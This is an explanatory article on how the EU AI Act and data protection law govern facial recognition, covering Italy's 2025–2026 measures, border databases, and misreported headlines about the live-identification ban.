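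The AI Act's scraping ban does not cover older databases that have stopped growing, and it does not directly prohibit customers from searching any database. The Commission's draft guidelines list comparing a photo with indexed pictures from the internet as a high-risk use. The GDPR covers both the scraping and the stored faces, but GDPR fines have been hard to enforce. Clearview argues that the GDPR does not apply to it because it has no office or customers in the EU.

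Italy has gone further than the GDPR. In 2021, it suspended the installation and use of video surveillance with facial recognition by public authorities and private parties in public places and places open to the public. It has since extended the suspension to the end of 2027. An Italian supermarket therefore cannot install cameras to recognise shoplifters, whatever safeguards it offers.

Italy's moratorium exempts authorities that prevent and prosecute crime, if the data protection authority gives a favourable opinion. Courts and prosecutors do not need that opinion when exercising judicial functions. The moratorium thus prohibits private uses that the AI Act only regulates, but can exempt the police uses that Article 5 restricts most.

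### Phones, bank logins and boarding gates

Not all facial recognition outside the ban is high-risk. Annex III excludes verification from its entry on remote identification, on the ground that confirming a claimed identity usually has less effect on people's rights. Using a face to unlock a phone, log in to a bank account or confirm who is taking an online exam therefore does not make a system high-risk. However, exam software that also monitors candidates for cheating falls under a separate entry on education.

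The Commission extends this treatment to some systems that search a database, such as a "smart corridor" at a concert or stadium. The corridor compares each visitor's face with those of everyone who has registered and lets those who match enter without stopping. The Commission considers that registered visitors actively take part. That reasoning fits unregistered people who walk into the corridor less well, because the system has to scan their faces to check whether they are in the database.

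Data protection law can still stop these systems. At Milan's Linate airport, passengers could register their faces and documents, then pass through security and boarding without showing a passport or boarding pass. Because passengers registered and presented themselves at the gates, the AI Act would probably not treat the system as remote identification. But Italy's data protection authority provisionally suspended the system in September 2025.

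The problem was that Linate stored the templates centrally, under the airport operator's control. In 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, had said that passengers should keep control of their templates, either by storing them on their own phones or by holding the only key to an encrypted copy kept by the airport. If someone steals a central database, passengers cannot change their faces as they would change a password.

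### Borders and national security

An airport e-gate normally only verifies a traveller's identity. The European Commission says that if the gate also compares the traveller's face with a criminal database, such as one held by Interpol, the system performs remote identification and is high-risk.

This is hard to reconcile with another of its examples, in which people entering a fenced-off area during a public event stand in a marked zone and face a scanner. The system checks them against a terrorism watchlist, but the Commission considers them actively involved. The reason may be that these visitors know about the watchlist check, whereas travellers may think the gate is only checking their passport. The draft does not give that explanation, and the Commission could resolve the conflict either way in a final version.

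Annex III also has a separate entry for border control, which covers systems that authorities use to detect, recognise or identify people, except to verify travel documents. A border system can therefore be high-risk even if it does not perform remote identification. The Commission's example is thermal cameras that detect people crossing at an unauthorised place.

The EU's Entry/Exit System stores the face images of non-EU nationals who come for short stays, usually with their fingerprints. It began operating in stages in October 2025 and normally keeps each record for three years. When a traveller returns, border officers can verify their identity by comparing their face with the stored image. If they cannot find a matching record, they can search the database to identify the traveller. Such a search seems to fall under the border-control item in Annex III. It is less clear whether comparing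 a traveller with their own record also falls under it, because the record is not a travel document.

AI components of the EU's large border and security databases, including the Entry/Exit System, have until 31 December 2030 to comply with the high-risk duties if they were in service before 2 August 2027 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 111*). Until then, the main limits on the Entry/Exit System come from its own regulation and data protection law. That regulation lets police search the database, under certain conditions, for an unknown suspect in a case of terrorism or other serious crime, so a photograph that a tourist gave at the border can later help police identify that tourist.

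Article 2(3) excludes from the Act systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether a public body or a private company uses them. An intelligence service may therefore scan faces in a railway station to find a foreign spy without breaking Article 5. If police use the same system to look for robbers, it no longer serves national security exclusively, and the Act applies to that use.

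Terrorism is harder to classify because it can be both a crime that police investigate and a threat to national security. An essay on Verfassungsblog warns that national security is hard to separate from public security, which adds to the legal uncertainty. EDRi fears that governments could invoke national security to use systems that Article 5 prohibits. The word "exclusively" limits that risk in law, but outsiders may find it hard to check what a secret system is for. National law and human rights law still apply to the intelligence service.

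### Eight everyday uses

The table shows how the law treats eight common uses. The duties for high-risk uses start on 2 December 2027 at the earliest.

| Use | Status under the AI Act | Other law that matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Unlocking your own phone | Not high-risk | GDPR, with little effect if the template stays on the phone |
| Passing a border gate that checks your face against your passport | Not high-risk | EU border rules |
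| Boarding a plane with a face you registered beforehand | Probably not high-risk | GDPR, which led to the suspension at Linate |
| Facing a camera at a stadium gate that looks for banned fans | Not high-risk | GDPR and national data protection law |
| Walking past a shop's ceiling cameras that look for known shoplifters | High-risk | GDPR; in Italy, also the moratorium |
| Police comparing a burglar's face on CCTV with their photo archive | High-risk, but no authorisation needed for initial identification | Law Enforcement Directive |
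| Police tracing a known suspect through recorded footage | High-risk, with authorisation required once Article 26(10) applies | Law Enforcement Directive |
| Police scanning a station live for an abducted child | Prohibited unless national law allows it and the search meets the Act's conditions; then high-risk | National enabling law |

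## How the ban has been overstated and understated

The EU's institutions considered three versions of the ban on live identification before agreeing on the current one. The strictest never became law, but old reports about it are still online and easy to mistake for descriptions of the Act.

### Three versions of the ban

The European Commission's April 2021 draft of the AI Act prohibited police from using live identification in public but already contained exceptions, as Biometric Update's *European data protection regulator argues biometric surveillance restrictions not strong enough* explained at the time. Each country could decide whether to allow the exceptions, as in the final Act. The draft's exception for suspects was looser than today's because it covered all 32 offences on the European arrest warrant list and required a maximum sentence of at least three years, rather than today's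 four.

Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the European Data Protection Supervisor, who monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, objected that the draft Act was not a complete ban. In June 2021 his office and the European Data Protection Board called for a general ban on using AI to recognise people's features in public, whatever the purpose. Ella Jakubowska of EDRi complained about the draft's many exceptions and wanted the law to become a "true ban" (Fortune, 2021).

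Biometric Update's *EU parliament majority now in favor of banning AI surveillance in public* reported in September 2022 that Renew, the European Parliament's third-largest group, had joined the Greens and the Socialists and Democrats in backing a ban. "We're going to ban what we believe is not according to our values," said Dragoș Tudorache, a Renew member and one of Parliament's two lead negotiators on the Act.

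In June 2023 Parliament voted for a text that deleted the exceptions to the ban on live identification in public spaces. The text also deleted the words that limited the ban to law enforcement, so the ban would have applied to shops and stadiums as well as the police.

That text was Parliament's opening position in negotiations with the Council, which represents the national governments. Several governments wanted more freedom for their police. In December 2023, the two sides agreed on a compromise that restored the exceptions and again limited the ban to law enforcement. Parliament approved the final law in March 2024, and the Council approved it in May.

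Reports from mid-2023 could lead readers to mistake Parliament's position for the law. Police Professional's *EU’s landmark regulation of AI risks compromising public safety*, published as the negotiations were starting, calls the text "the new rules" and describes in the present tense how they work. It also lists bans that members of Parliament had added, including one on live identification in public spaces. The article mentions the coming negotiations, but someone who skims it to learn what the new rules contain will find a total ban.

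Amnesty International UK welcomed "the ban on abusive surveillance" in a press release about the same vote, and warned of the consequences if the final law allowed the technology. Both texts described Parliament's position correctly, but they became misleading six months later, when the negotiators agreed on something else.

### Which conditions the headlines left out

The ban covers real-time identification in public spaces for law enforcement, with exceptions. Few headlines have room for all of that, so it helps to check what each one leaves out.

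The eight examples below run from 2021 to 2026. The earliest, from the technology news site Tech Observer, describes the Commission's first draft. Biometric Update's *EU issues guidelines clarifying banned AI uses* covered the release of the Commission guidelines in February 2025. The last three are headlines about a Commission press briefing on Italy: one from the news agency ANSA, which appeared in La Provincia Unica Tv's *Ue* (2026), one from Euronews, and one from the Brussels news site Eunews, for Magenta's article *EU warns Italy over facial recognition* (2026).

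| Date | Headline or statement | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | Tech Observer: the draft contains "a ban on most surveillance" | Real time, public space, law enforcement, exceptions |
| September 2022 | Tudorache in Biometric Update: "We're going to ban" biometric identification in public spaces | Real time, law enforcement, exceptions |
| Mid-2023 | Police Professional: the new rules ban real-time identification in publicly accessible spaces | Law enforcement, exceptions |
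| May 2024 | Biometric Update: "Real-time remote biometrics banned in EU" | Public space, law enforcement, exceptions |
| February 2025 | Biometric Update: banned uses include "real-time biometric identification" | Public space, law enforcement, exceptions |
| 30 July 2026 | ANSA: the AI Act bans facial recognition in public spaces | Real time, law enforcement, exceptions |
| 30 July 2026 | Euronews: Brussels says it is "banned in public spaces" | Real time, law enforcement, exceptions |
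| 31 July 2026 | Eunews: "Using AI to monitor citizens breaks the rules" | Real time, public space, law enforcement, exceptions |

Tudorache and Police Professional were describing what Parliament wanted, so their statements are inaccurate only if read as descriptions of the final Act. These examples also don't show how common the mistake is.

All eight headlines leave out law enforcement. This omission is serious because it makes a rule for the police look like a rule for everyone. A shopper who had read only these headlines would reasonably assume that a supermarket's face-matching cameras broke the AI Act. The Act treats such cameras as high-risk but does not ban them, and the main obstacle to using them is the GDPR.

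Biometric Update's May 2024 report qualifies its headline further down, where it says that the ban applies in public spaces and has exceptions for cases such as kidnapping and terrorism. But it describes these as exceptions "for law enforcement", which implies that the ban covers everyone and that the police are partly exempt. That would have been a fair summary if negotiators had added police exceptions to Parliament's text, but in the Act they adopted, the police are the main group that the ban covers. The February 2025 article also mentions exceptions further down and has the same problem, since it refers to "carve-outs for law enforcement agencies and border control".

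Specialists have overstated the ban too. EDRi believes the Act already bans remote identification by anyone other than the police, which is roughly what Parliament had wanted for live use.

### The Commission's briefing of 30 July 2026

In late July 2026 the Italian government tried to speed its police decree through parliament. On 30 July a journalist asked about the draft at the European Commission's daily press briefing, and two news organisations published different versions of the answer.

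In the English edition of Il Sole 24 Ore, the spokesperson calls facial recognition in accessible public spaces "a practice prohibited by the AI Act" and concludes that "this is a clear ban". In Magenta's article for Eunews, the spokesperson says the Act bans live biometric identification in public, "barring strictly limited exceptions". The Eunews version leaves out only that the ban is limited to law enforcement use. The Il Sole version also leaves out that the ban covers only real-time identification and has exceptions, so it describes a far broader ban than the one in the Act.

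Il Sole's English text is a machine translation, but that probably doesn't explain the difference, because the Italian reports mention no exceptions either. Sky TG24's *Riconoscimento facciale, Ue* (2026) gives the same remarks at length in Italian without any. Sarda News' *Riconoscimento facciale, Bruxelles* (2026), a repost of a story from the news agency Adnkronos, names the spokesperson as Thomas Regnier and translates the answer differently, again without exceptions. Domani's *No alle schedature di Stato* has a third wording, which says facial recognition in accessible public spaces is simply "proibito" (prohibited).

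The machine translation does seem to have caused a smaller error. In Il Sole's English version, the ban "will come into force by the end of this year", although it has applied since February 2025. Sky's Italian report has "diventerà esecutivo", which is closer to "will become enforceable". Even that is puzzling, because the penalty rules had applied since August 2025. Regnier may have been thinking of 2 August 2026, three days after the briefing, when many of the Act's remaining provisions were due to apply.

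The Commission's recording of the briefing, which Eunews links to, is the definitive record of what Regnier said. The written reports suggest that he probably gave the short answer, without exceptions. Only Eunews includes the exceptions, and the code of its English page contains formatting from a chatbot's interface, so software may have translated or reworded the text. Among the other reports, Sky and ANSA use the same words and may share a source, but Adnkronos and Domani appear to have translated the remark separately. Regnier may still have mentioned the exceptions elsewhere in the briefing, and the Italian reporters may have cut them.

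Some of the coverage also went beyond what any version of the answer contains. The fiercest argument in Italy was about the plan to store visitors' biometric data for seven days. Il Sole 24 Ore reported that the spokesperson confirmed the opposition's view that this was incompatible with EU law. But none of the quotations mentions storing data, and Regnier declined to judge the Italian draft before knowing all the details.

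Il Sole also called the briefing the EU's "veto", and Domani's headline called it a slap for Giorgia Meloni, the prime minister. The Commission cannot veto a national decree. If it believes a decree breaks EU law, it can open infringement proceedings, which may end at the Court of Justice.

Brando Benifei, who had led the negotiations for Parliament alongside Tudorache, was more careful. Magenta reports that he announced an urgent question to the Commission and said the draft decree risked allowing mass collection of biometric data "contrary to the spirit of European legislation". That wording leaves open whether the draft broke the law's actual terms.

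The briefing still had political weight. Sources in the prime minister's office responded that Italy would continue to respect the AI Act. Antonio Tajani, the foreign minister, told reporters that the EU had given guidelines and Italy would follow them. Sky TG24's *Riconoscimento facciale, il governo approva il decreto. Cosa cambia* (2026) links the changes the cabinet made on 4 August to the EU's "richiamo", or reprimand. The government was also under pressure from Forza Italia, Tajani's own party, whose objections stopped a committee vote in the lower house on the same day.

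The decree applied from 30 September, and the next day McConvey wrote in a Biometric Update headline that Italy had switched on real-time facial recognition. The Act had always let Italy pass such a law, though readers who remembered the "clear ban" of July might have thought Italy was defying the EU. The October headline exaggerates in the other direction, because the decree allowed police to ask a prosecutor for permission to run a particular search but did not switch on any cameras.

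### Did the Act legalise mass surveillance?

Some critics claim the opposite, that the Act permitted governments to conduct biometric mass surveillance. The campaigners best known for opposing the exceptions worded their objections differently.

*EU*, Amnesty International's statement on the provisional deal of December 2023, condemns the "decision to not ban public mass surveillance". Amnesty objected to what the Act failed to prohibit. It had wanted to ban both companies and states from making, selling, exporting or using facial recognition for identification.

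EDRi's 2024 guide calls the Act "a potentially dystopian step towards legalising live public facial recognition". The same guide describes the Act as an "in-principle ban" and counts it as a win that police who ignore the ban will be breaking EU law.

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, defended face surveillance as a way to find missing children and criminal suspects. Patrick Breyer, then a German member of the European Parliament for the Pirate Party, replied that with false positives of up to 99%, it "cannot be called a 'targeted search'". He also argued that the technology discriminates against under-represented groups and discourages people from expressing themselves freely.

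None of these statements is an outright claim that the Act legalised mass surveillance. Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann (2025) came closer in *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation*. On 22 January 2025, eleven days before the ban began to apply, they wrote that "in a matter of days" governments across the EU would have the power to use AI to track citizens in public spaces.

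The argument behind the claim has three premises:

1. The Act permits some live identification.
2. Permitting it amounts to legalising it.
3. The use that the Act permits is mass surveillance.

The Act lets governments create exceptions to the ban, but does not itself authorise any police force to use live facial recognition. Recital 38 states that the Act is not meant to provide the legal basis that police need under data protection law. So when the ban began to apply on 2 February 2025, no government gained a power to track people.

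The investigation by Maggiore and colleagues drew on internal documents about governments' lobbying for more freedom, which does help explain why the ban has exceptions. But the quoted sentence describes the start of a prohibition as if it were the start of a new power. Magenta makes a milder version of this mistake. It says authorities may use live recognition in three circumstances from February 2025, but doesn't mention that they first need a national law.

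EDRi built part of its strategy on this point. Its guide urges campaigners to keep the exceptions out of national law and mentions strong indications of support in Austria and Germany. The German Bundestag still approved a bill for the federal police two years later.

Whether permission under the AI Act amounts to legalisation depends on what the law was before 2025. EDRi says that no EU country had ever explicitly allowed live facial recognition in public. Governments were still interested in it. Germany's federal police, for example, tested it on volunteers at Berlin's Südkreuz station in 2017 and 2018.

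The AI Act reduced what national parliaments can legalise. Under the Law Enforcement Directive, it was probably already unlawful in most of the EU for police to scan crowds without a suitable national law. But no EU rule specific to live identification stopped a parliament from passing such a law or limited the law to a fixed list of offences. A government could have tried to defend live searches for burglars in court as strictly necessary. Since February 2025 it cannot, because ordinary burglary is not on the Act's list.

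EDRi's argument is stronger as a prediction about politics. It warned that the Act could become a "blueprint" for surveillance, because a government can copy the exceptions and present the result as European law. Italy's decree fits that description, as Magenta notes that the decree's article on live identification essentially repeats the Act's exceptions. Sweden also passed a law within two years of the ban taking effect. The timing supports EDRi but doesn't prove that the Act led to these laws. Police forces were already interested in the technology, and without the Act some countries might have passed looser laws.

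**Whether the permitted use is mass surveillance.** Even an accurate system can produce a share of false alerts as high as Breyer's figure of 99%. In the earlier stadium example, checking 50,000 visitors against a list of 1,000 faces produces about 50 false alerts. If one wanted person attends and the system finds them, 50 of the 51 alerts are wrong, or about 98%.

The number of false alerts depends mostly on the length of the watchlist. If police are looking for one kidnapped child, the same crowd requires only 50,000 comparisons, and the system would produce a false alert at about one event in twenty. A high share of wrong alerts is therefore a good argument against long watchlists, but a weak one against the narrowest searches the Act allows. Real systems may also make more mistakes than this example assumes, especially with poor images.

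Breyer's objection to the word "targeted" does not depend on error rates, however, because even a search for one child scans the whole crowd.

Whether that counts as mass surveillance depends on the definition. EDRi uses the term for monitoring people through their biometric data in an "untargeted or arbitrarily-targeted way". A search for one child falls outside this definition if "targeted" refers to the person police are looking for, but almost any live search in a busy place falls within it if the word refers to the people whose faces the system processes. EDRi clearly means the second, since it objects that such systems treat everyone as "guilty until proven innocent".

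The Act's recitals give some support to the second reading, because they justify the ban partly by its effect on the private lives of a large part of the population. But mass surveillance usually means continuous monitoring, with no particular suspect and no end date. The Act's limits on each authorisation separate a single search from permanent monitoring, but only if the authorities enforce them. If an Italian prosecutor approved one fifteen-day search after another at the same railway station, each for a different suspect, the cameras could scan every traveller for months.
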